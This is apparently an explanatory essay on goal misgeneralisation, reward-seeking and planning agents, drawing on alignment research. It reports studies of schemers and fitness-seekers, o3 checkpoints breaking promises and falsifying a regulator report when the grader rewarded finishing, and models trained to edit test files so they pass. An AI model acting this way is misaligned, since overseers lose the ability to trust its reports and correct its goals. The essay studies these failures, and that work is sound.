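In the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Real training data will more often include a few cases that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, among many that don't. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many of these distinguishing cases are needed, and whether a different training objective can make better use of them.

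They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese in a maze, with a proxy, such as reaching the top left corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in that corner. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount $C$. The share of distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ in deployment.

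Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average return over the training levels, and in practice stops near the maximum. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. A policy that always runs to the corner loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01, so a run that stops within 0.02 of the best could stop at this policy. In deployment this policy falls short by more than $\beta C$. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits this result whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, but whether it happens depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for.

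The alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the return a policy gets on a level $\theta$ and the best return that any policy could get there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return under the true goal. An adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy's regret is greatest, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

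$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The proxy goal now leads to high regret even if the levels that expose it are rare in ordinary training. Suppose the corner-runner gets nothing when the cheese is elsewhere and an ideal policy gets 1. The corner-runner's regret averages 0.01 on the ordinary training mix, but rises to 1 when the adversary picks only levels with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every deployment mix drawn from the same space of levels. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that developers can train on them. It also assumes that the reward is reliable on those levels, which are the unusual situations where designers are most likely to have got it wrong.

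The researchers tested the idea in three grid-world games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent needed keys to open chests. The usual levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so that an agent that overvalued keys would waste its time. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10% and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels.

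Ordinary training drew new levels from a fixed mix. Two regret-based methods used an adversary instead. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also creates similar levels by making small random edits to the stored ones. To calculate regret, both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level, and an "oracle" version calculates the true maximum with an algorithm written for that game.

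In the corner and keys games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing, though 1% was enough in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in the corner game, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

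The practical methods were less dependable. Each failed when the share of distinguishing levels in the original mix fell below some threshold, because an adversary that only replays levels cannot replay one it has never drawn. ACCEL also edits levels, but its edits in the main experiments did not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. When the edits could do so, ACCEL prevented the failure even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. In the keys game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom achieves a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so the highest recorded return was far below the maximum possible. The estimated regret on the most useful levels was therefore too low, and the adversary did not select them. The oracle avoids this by solving each level exactly, but nobody has an equivalent for open-ended tasks.

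### Values that did carry over

The game-playing agents had no concept of a coin before training. Language models already have concepts such as honesty from pretraining, which could give them a different inductive bias. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behaviour rewarded in some situations spreads to others.

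The OpenAI researchers generated conversations designed to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, across twelve fields such as law and education. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They replaced 5% of one model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model trained with the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separately constructed evaluations, which covered topics including deception, reward hacking and health advice. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and worse on 3.

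A narrower version of the experiment, in which the extra 5% consisted entirely of health conversations, is better evidence of generalisation. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On a test of reward hacking in impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. Learning only to be careful about medicine would not explain that improvement.

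The reward appears to have caused the change. When the researchers kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. More frequent refusals explain only part of the gain. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. This counts against the idea that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

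The trained behaviour was also harder to undo. An instruction to play a bad medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score on five health and mental health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the new model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. Later training on bad medical advice also had less effect on the new model. In that experiment, however, the researchers compared it with a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general.

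These results are good evidence that a trained policy need not learn only a narrow proxy. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that training acts on broad traits, or on a whole persona, and so changes behaviour in many fields. This breadth can also do harm, as earlier studies they cite found that models trained to write insecure code went on to give harmful advice and deceive people in unrelated areas. None of the tests by Jagadeesh and colleagues works quite like the displaced coin test, which forced a choice between the intended goal and a known rival. A model that had learned to be honest and one that had learned to produce whatever a grader would mark as honest could both have made most of these gains.

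## When the policy aims at the grader's judgement

A model is *reward-seeking* if it gives whatever answers its grader (the process that scores its outputs) will mark as honest. As long as the grader rewards honesty, this model and an honest one give the same answers, so neither their users nor the training algorithm can tell them apart.

Two tidying robots could differ in the same way. One tidies because its owner likes a tidy room, and the other because it has worked out that a reward model scores a photograph taken from the doorway. Both put the books on the shelf, and a person could watch them in a thousand rooms without noticing a difference. But if both robots learn that the camera can't see behind the sofa, only the second will start hiding things there. An experimenter can only tell them apart by changing what they believe about the scoring.

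More varied training may not help here. It taught the CoinRun agents to find coins anywhere because they lost points when the coin moved, and the resulting updates changed them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a reward-seeking policy keeps its high score in each new situation as long as it predicts the grader correctly, so training cannot penalise the strategy. The policy becomes a problem when the grader is mistaken, or when there is no grader and nothing ties the policy's behaviour to what the developers intended.

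### Reward as an end and as a means

A model might pursue reward for its own sake (*terminal* reward-seeking) or to protect or advance some other goal (*instrumental* reward-seeking). In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) describes the terminal case as a model that values some part of the reward process during the current *episode*, the period over which training pushes the model to optimise. He calls the instrumental case a *schemer*. A schemer has a goal that extends beyond the episode, understands that it is in training, and scores well because it expects this to bring it, or other AIs, more power later. Carlsmith contrasts both with a "training saint", which directly pursues the goal that the reward specifies.

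The schemer's strategy assumes that scoring well in training protects its goal, and that a goal which survives training will later have enough power behind it to justify the effort. Carlsmith finds both assumptions doubtful. Training keeps adjusting the weights even when the model scores well, and this may change its goal too, especially if the goal is a mix of habits and impulses that the network doesn't store separately from its abilities.

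Terminal reward-seekers could also differ in whose reward they count. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* notes that training text usually refers to an AI by one name, so a model might treat reward to any copy of itself as its own. Training would work against this wherever episodes interact. For example, developers might reward a model for admitting in a second episode that it had cheated in the first. A model that cared about all its future episodes might keep quiet so that it could go on cheating, and would lose reward in the current episode. Assuming a model is a reward-seeker, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance that it cares only about the current episode, 25% that it looks further ahead and protects that motive from training, and 20% that it looks further ahead but does not protect the motive.

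*Reward hacking* is a behaviour that need not come from either motive. A coding model might learn the habit of marking every difficult test to be skipped, without representing a grader at all. And a reward-seeker might never hack if its grader rewarded only good work.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to predict which motives survive training. It follows the consequences of a "cognitive pattern", some part of a network's processing that drives its behaviour. The pattern produces an output, the output earns a reward, the reward makes training strengthen or weaken the pattern, and a strengthened pattern has more influence once developers deploy the model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of its originators, lists patterns that could aim at different points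 in this chain:

- *Kludges* pursue a collection of things that happened to earn reward in training, such as writing expected test results into a program or flattering the user.
- *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or influence in deployment, as an end. Terminal reward-seekers belong here.
- *Schemers* pursue influence in deployment for the sake of something it would let them do.

If each kind of policy is as well adapted to training as it can be, they all behave alike in training, including using the same hacks, but they diverge in new situations. A kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry out a completely new strategy competently, whereas a capable reward-seeker has a reason to look for one.

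Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons why training might settle on a fitness-seeker. The first is that a single goal that applies in every task gets reinforced more often than a habit that helps in only one. The second is that a schemer, which shares that advantage, also needs a step of reasoning to check whether reward still serves its real goal. In training it always does, so the step never changes the schemer's behaviour and may weaken from lack of use. Neither reason is conclusive, since networks do not always learn the simplest goal. The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out what AIs might conclude by reflecting on their own motives, which could be the main influence.

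The first reason can be put into numbers. *Physics of RL* sorts every attempt at a task into those where the model reasons about reward and those where it relies on skills specific to the task. If $p$ is the probability of the first kind, $s$ its average score and $l$ the average score of the second kind, the expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Let $p = \sigma(z)$ and $l = \sigma(w)$, where $z$ and $w$ are adjustable numbers and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in direct preference optimisation. The slopes that training follows are then

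$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

Suppose reasoning about reward works better at first, with $s = 0.7$ and $l = 0.3$, but occurs in only one attempt in a thousand. The slope for reward-seeking is 0.0004 and the slope for ordinary skill is 0.21, about 500 times steeper. With equal learning rates, the ordinary skill will probably catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common. Now suppose there are 1,000 such tasks, and that reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks but the skills do not carry over at all. The slopes for reward-seeking add up to 0.4, steeper than the slope for any one skill.

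In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking needed more varied training to take over when it was rarer at the start. More variety could therefore remove a narrow proxy, such as running right, while favouring a policy that aims at the grader's judgement in every task. This is a toy model, though, and the essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. Other broadly useful skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over between tasks, and if they accounted for most of this transfer, reward-seeking would lose its advantage.

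### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used the definition of reward-seeking to measure it. If a model acts on beliefs about its grader, then changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. They changed the beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat some claim as true. They didn't put the claim in the prompt because a model might not accept an odd claim there, or might suspect a trick.

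Most of the experiments concerned choices of coding style that have no right answer. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.

1. The researchers write descriptions of an imaginary world in which OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops.
2. A language model expands the descriptions into about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the users. The documents describe only what each of them favours, never how an AI responds, so that the model has no behaviour to copy.
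3. The researchers finetune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies write code, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

Writing $R$ for the rate of a feature $f$, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. If 80% of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 percentage points. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate $R$ with $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a feature that already appears 95% of the time can rise by at most 5 points.

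An earlier version changed only one party's preference at a time, and it did not work. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to help its users might adopt a style because the grader rewards it, assuming that users like the style too. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences removes that explanation.

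To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it measured the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at identifying which party the model serves most.

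*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) had already used synthetic documents to change a model's behaviour in this way. According to Højmark and colleagues, the documents taught the model what reward models prefer, and it then behaved accordingly. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set out to produce a model with this objective, whereas the 2026 experiments looked for the same tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it.

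### What happened as o3 trained

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 that the public used. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style choices and every pairing of grader, users, OpenAI leadership and the fictional EU law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

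Averaged over all 14, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whichever party the researchers set against it. The estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 1.000 in all three pairings with the grader. Pairings without the grader changed much less, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on the short programming tasks, but the evidence for any increase was weak on a set of longer exercises.

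A more troubling experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a restricted editing tool to finish a programming job, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It could therefore finish the job only by breaking its promise. One copy of each checkpoint had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with log-odds calculated from those rates.

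| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. In a second test, the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report to regulators. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

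The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at about the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Training on documents that described the grader as rewarding finishing therefore changed its behaviour little, while training on those that described the grader as rewarding honesty changed it a lot. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents greatly reduced promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that thousands of pages about honesty and promises made the model more honest regardless of who was said to favour honesty. This would affect all the rates in the table, so the comparison between the two copies is more informative than any single rate.

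Later checkpoints might also be better at using what the documents had taught them. The late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning. When the researchers kept only the answers in which a model correctly recalled someone's preference, the average gap still grew. That check had little early data, since on ten of the 14 sets it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers. The increase also remained when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length.

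Each rate comes from a single finetuned copy. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the rates differed by at most six points. The repeats shared over 80% of their documents, so fully independent ones would probably have varied more. Even so, the difference between 16 and 78 points is much too large for that variation to explain. A bigger uncertainty is that all the evidence of growth over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks.

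### Models trained to reward-hack

If reward hacking were only a set of habits, training a model to hack should not make it more responsive to new information about its grader. Højmark and colleagues tested this prediction on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where any solution that passed the tests was rewarded. Both models had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

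The researchers measured how far the choice between comprehensions and loops followed the grader, averaged over the three parties opposed to it. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to hack. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, which has nothing to do with comprehensions, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something more general than its particular hack. Redwood had independently noticed that the gpt-oss model reasoned more openly about reward than the Kimi model. It is unclear why the same kind of training affected the two models so differently.

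*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) had already found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misbehave in situations unlike its training, according to the summary by Højmark and colleagues. They suggest that such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Developers can reduce the problem through *inoculation prompting*, in which they instruct the model during training to do the unwanted thing, so that what they reward no longer conflicts with what they asked for. The model can still generalise badly.

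### Turner's objection

Turner thinks most reward hacking is specification gaming, and so isn't evidence that a model wants reward. He traces the confusion between the two to a 2016 definition of reward hacking by Amodei and colleagues, which covered both raising the reward signal for its own sake and finding unintended solutions to a task.

Turner also doesn't accept a model's written reasoning as proof. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how its training text describes AIs. It may want reward as a means to something else, or for itself. This caution is fair for the most striking o3 transcripts, which Højmark and colleagues say they hand-picked. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but an attached note described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model decided to satisfy the grader.

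The experiments with opposite beliefs don't depend on interpreting such remarks. Neither loose talk about reward nor a fixed habit would make a model switch styles when the grader's preference changed. Evidence from inside a network supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents more and less hackable training tasks differently, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using what it represented about the grader.

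None of this distinguishes terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, because both kinds of model would follow the grader. A model acting out the stereotype of a reward-chasing AI would also follow it.

The o3 results also do not meet Turner's test, which requires a model to choose reward over finishing the task and to try to influence the reward signal. In the promise experiment, the model had to break a promise to finish the task, so when the grader rewarded finishing, a model optimising for completion and a model optimising for reward would both have broken it. The late checkpoint usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which is hard to explain if it was optimising only for completion. But it did not try to alter the grader. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to rewrite its own reward function, which it did in far fewer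 than 1% of about 33,000 trials. A policy can optimise strongly for its grader's verdict without trying to alter the grader, so Turner's forecast and the o3 measurements could both be right.

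## Agents that plan with a learned utility function

Højmark and colleagues had to infer what o3 was aiming at from changes in its behaviour, because any objective it had was somewhere in the weights of its policy. In an explicit-objective design, the value model is separate, so engineers can read the score it gives each plan and change how it scores plans.

### The planning loop

When the tidying robot enters a living room, it goes through five steps.

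1. It proposes several plans, each a sequence of actions.
2. For each plan, its world model predicts the room that would result, or several possible rooms with a probability for each.
3. Its value model scores the predicted rooms.
4. It starts to carry out the plan with the highest expected score.
5. After a few actions it looks at the room again and returns to step 1.

If $C$ is the set of proposed plans and $s$ the present state of the room, the robot chooses

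$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in C} \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid s, p)\, u(s')$$

This is the earlier rule for single actions applied to whole plans, with $B$ again the world model's probability and $u$ the utility.

Suppose ten things are out of place and the half-finished jigsaw is on the table. From the owner's past choices, the robot has learned the utility function

$$u = \text{items put away} - 0.1 \times \text{minutes taken} - w \times \text{jigsaw broken}$$

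where the last quantity is 1 if the jigsaw breaks and 0 if it doesn't. The robot considers three plans.

| Plan | Items | Minutes | Chance of breaking the jigsaw | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everything, moving the jigsaw to the sideboard | 10 | 20 | 30% | **6.5** | 5.0 | −10.0 |
| Work around the jigsaw | 8 | 15 | 5% | 6.25 | **6.0** | 3.5 |
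| Clear only the floor | 5 | 10 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.0** |

At w = 5 the robot moves the jigsaw, because that plan has the highest score, 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. If further feedback from the owner raises the weight to 10, the robot works around the jigsaw, and at 60 it stays away from the table. The world model and the search are the same in all three cases. A trained policy would need more training on the new reward before it behaved differently.

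Because the robot keeps looking at the room, it can also respond to changes. If the owner carries the jigsaw away just as the robot starts, none of the plans can break it. The scores become 8, 6.5 and 4, so the robot clears everything.

The loop can fail even when the utility function is exactly right. If the world model put the risk of moving the jigsaw at 5% instead of 30%, that plan would score 7.5 at w = 10, and the robot would choose it. The robot also can't choose a plan that is missing from $C$, such as sliding a board under the jigsaw before lifting it.

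### How much of the choice the search makes

A trained network often supplies the candidate plans. The more this network narrows the options, the less the value model affects which plan the agent chooses.

In *best-of-n sampling*, a proposal network generates $n$ complete plans or answers, the value model scores them all, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) describes a similar planner. An "actor", which can be the world model itself or a separate language model, proposes sequences of actions. The world model simulates them, a critic estimates a penalty for each, and the planner picks the sequence with the lowest penalty. Designers can widen the search by generating more candidates, and can add further penalties for breaking safety rules.

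If a proposal network suggests a certain plan 1% of the time, sixteen independent samples have only about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of including it, however highly the value model would score it. Choosing the best of sixteen can make a plan at most sixteen times as likely as it was under the proposal network alone. The network therefore still largely determines which plan is chosen, and if it learned the wrong goal in training, all sixteen plans may serve that goal.

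*Model-predictive control* (MPC), a long-established method in industrial control, searches for a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first few, and then plans again from what it observes. It needs no proposal network. The candidates can be random sequences, a list of standard manoeuvres, or one sequence that the program keeps adjusting in the direction that improves its score. In these versions the search makes the whole choice, within the range of actions that the designers let it consider. But it ignores anything beyond the horizon. A robot that plans fifteen movements ahead will find no benefit in emptying a drawer that it will need an hour later. One remedy is to add a critic's estimate $V$ of what follows the last predicted state:

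$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_H)$$

*Tree search* branches at every step instead of comparing complete plans. The program tries an action in the world model, then several actions that could follow it, and uses a critic to value the situations where it stops. AlphaZero also has a trained policy network, which gives each action a prior probability $P$. At each branching point, the program explores the action with the highest value of

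$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average result the search has found for the action so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the action, $N(s)$ is the total for all actions, and $c$ is a constant. Take $c = 1$ and two actions with priors of 0.7 and 0.1. When $N(s)$ is 1 and the program has tried neither action, their second terms are 0.7 and 0.1. After 100 tries, 50 of each action, they are 0.14 and 0.02, so $Q$ has much more influence. The policy network matters most in short searches, while longer ones depend more on the critic, which is also a trained network.

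*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to do part of the search. The network receives the current plan, the critic's estimate for the state where the plan would end, and how small changes to the plan would alter that estimate. It outputs an improved plan. During training, the world model and critic stay fixed while the network learns to make adjustments that lower the predicted cost. A planner trained this way could generalise badly to new situations, as a policy can, but the critic can still score its plans.

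### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and AMI Labs, wants to build general AI systems around this kind of planning. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) describes an agent made of separate modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts what would follow from imagined actions. A cost module rates the predicted states by how much "discomfort" they would involve, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A cost is a utility with the sign reversed.

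The cost module has two parts. The *intrinsic cost*, which is hard-wired and never learns, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or the breaking of a hard-coded rule, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The *critic* is trainable and predicts the future intrinsic cost. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes that LeCun co-wrote, suggests that culture, norms and other people's influence correspond to changes in the critic. These influences can therefore change what discomfort the agent expects, but not what counts as discomfort.

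For a particular job, the agent also has a *task objective* $T$, which measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and *guardrail objectives* $G$, fixed terms meant to keep it safe. In simplified form, it looks for the actions that give

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; T(s_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} G(s_t)$$

The task objective applies to the final state, while the guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way. If the tidying robot has a guardrail against swinging its arm near a person, a plan that does so gets a high cost even if it leaves the room tidy. But because the costs are added together, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any finite guardrail cost. The guardrail works as a firm rule only if its cost exceeds the largest possible gain on the task, or if the search rejects plans that violate it.

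LeCun extends the scheme to long tasks by having the system plan at several levels. For a trip from his office to Paris, a high-level planner first chooses to go to the airport. A lower-level planner then takes minimising the distance to the airport as its objective and works out how to get a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level, and he argues that this makes such systems safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

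In his lecture *World Models* (April 2026), LeCun advised researchers, as he had in 2024, to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. He would still use reinforcement learning to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. He contrasts planning with "action prediction", which maps a state directly to an action with no way to imagine the consequences, and he classes agents based on language models as action prediction. That classification is too strong for models like o3, which wrote out reasoning about what their grader would reward before they acted. But o3 had no separate objective that engineers could replace.

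An agent built according to this advice would still need a critic to judge what happens beyond its planning horizon, and a critic can learn the wrong thing from an accurate reward, as the one in CoinRun did.

### What to put in the intrinsic cost

Every other part of LeCun's agent serves the cost module, so how the agent treats people depends on what that module contains. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make the agent care about people. LeCun's 2022 proposal gives only a few brief suggestions, such as making the agent feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. The proposal also mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives, and Byrnes argues that these could work against human control. For example, an agent with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to stop people from deciding whether to recharge it.

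No one can write the prosocial part by hand, so Byrnes supposes that developers would have to train it on examples. People could rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether humans nearby feel joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Developers would combine the ratings, counting pain as a negative, and train a network to predict the combined score. They would then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

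The frozen network would have to give sensible scores in situations unlike any that people had rated. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin, so that they constantly thank it. The network could give this scene its highest scores for company, joy and praise, and its lowest for pain. He does not predict that the agent would do this, since its critic might rate the plan badly. But the critic can also be wrong about plans the agent has never tried. A planner makes both problems harder because it searches for plans with unusually good scores, and so tends to find ones that the network or the critic has scored too highly.

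One reply is that the intrinsic cost would take in *latent variables* rather than raw video. These are the compressed description of a scene that the perception module and world model produce, and they might represent whether a person is happy instead of the pixels of a smiling face. Byrnes accepts that this could help the frozen network generalise, but he doubts that it would remove the problem, and the critic's problem would remain. The labels would also be harder to obtain, because if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right score may depend on which of the two the latent variables represent, and people can't easily tell. The meaning of the latent variables would also shift as the world model kept learning, while the network that scores them stayed fixed.

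Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate the latent variables into readable text, and updating the world model slowly enough for the cost module and the people overseeing it to keep up. He suggested that the model's most abstract concepts should change little over any five-year period. This would ease the mismatch, but it would also slow the agent's ability to form new concepts, which LeCun wants it to have.

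Byrnes thinks a suitable cost function probably exists, because people have innate drives towards kindness. He guesses that the human equivalent would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of simplified code.

### Learning what is unsafe in a simulator

A value model needs examples of bad outcomes, which are dangerous to collect in the real world. ReQueST, a method from 2020, collects them inside a world model. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers first train the world model on old recordings that contain no rewards. A program then constructs imaginary sequences that would be especially informative, a person labels them, and the labels are used to train a reward model. The program uses the improved reward model to construct more sequences, and the cycle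 repeats.

This is slow. In a car-racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that ReQueST took over three minutes to construct each 50-step sequence. For the version with the best results, the person would have spent about four hours waiting. Their own method, DROPJ, has a person drive inside the world model instead:

1. The researchers train a world model on 600 recorded drives, including some deliberately unsafe ones.
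2. A person drives in this learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose.
3. The person looks at 500 pairs of short clips from these drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person also says which is better.
4. A reward model learns from the answers, and the car uses it with the world model to plan by model-predictive control.

The answers in step 3 let the reward model treat safety differently from other preferences. The training target for the probability that the person prefers clip A is 1 when only A is safe, and 0.75 when both clips are safe but A is better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. No finite gap gives a probability of 1, so training towards that target keeps widening the gap. The paper presents a proof that this makes the reward model put safety first.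 The argument shows that safety answers generally have more influence on training, but not that the car will always choose the safer plan.

While driving, the car compares 15 sequences of 15 actions each, such as going straight, turning or braking. It carries out the first four actions of the best sequence and then plans again. In a drive of 1,000 steps, it chooses a sequence 250 times, without using a policy network.

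For comparison, the researchers trained a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the game's true reward, which gives 10 points for each new patch of track and deducts 1 for each step on the grass or kerb. This policy reached an average return of about 2,800, the highest of any method, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The methods that used a world model needed no driving in the actual game beyond the original recordings.

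Adding the safety questions reduced the time the car spent on the grass, compared with asking only which clip was better (p = 0.004, or 0.02 when the person could also call the clips equal). The car slowed down for corners, and its return was significantly lower than that of the version trained on preferences with ties. The statistical tests compare ten drives by the best model of each kind, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. However, a second person's answers produced a car that never touched the grass and had an average return of 2,086, close to the original's.

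The system tolerated some kinds of error much better than others. The car still mostly stayed on the road when the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, but not when they corrupted more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips. A world model trained on only 25 recorded drives still worked fairly well, but with 10 the car could barely drive.

In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, the researchers varied the training targets for different dangers. When the targets for potholes and collisions were slightly lower than the target for grass, the car stayed on the road more but hit more obstacles. Lowering only the collision target also made the car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them. These changes took more work than changing the jigsaw's weight, because the targets affect how the reward model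 learns, so the researchers had to retrain it each time. They did not have to retrain a policy.

They also changed the colours of the track. The car could handle a change to the colour of either the road or the grass, but drove much worse when both changed. The researchers think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. The model scored latent variables, as in the reply to Byrnes, but apparently still relied on colour. Nobody had chosen the new colours to fool it, and with only 15 candidates at a time, the planner had little opportunity to find its mistakes.

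## How optimisation magnifies errors in a value model

A planner that compares thousands of plans, instead of the racing car's 15, is more likely to choose one that its value model scores far too highly. *Overoptimisation* means raising a value model's score until the true value it stands for levels off or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

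### Choosing the luckiest plan

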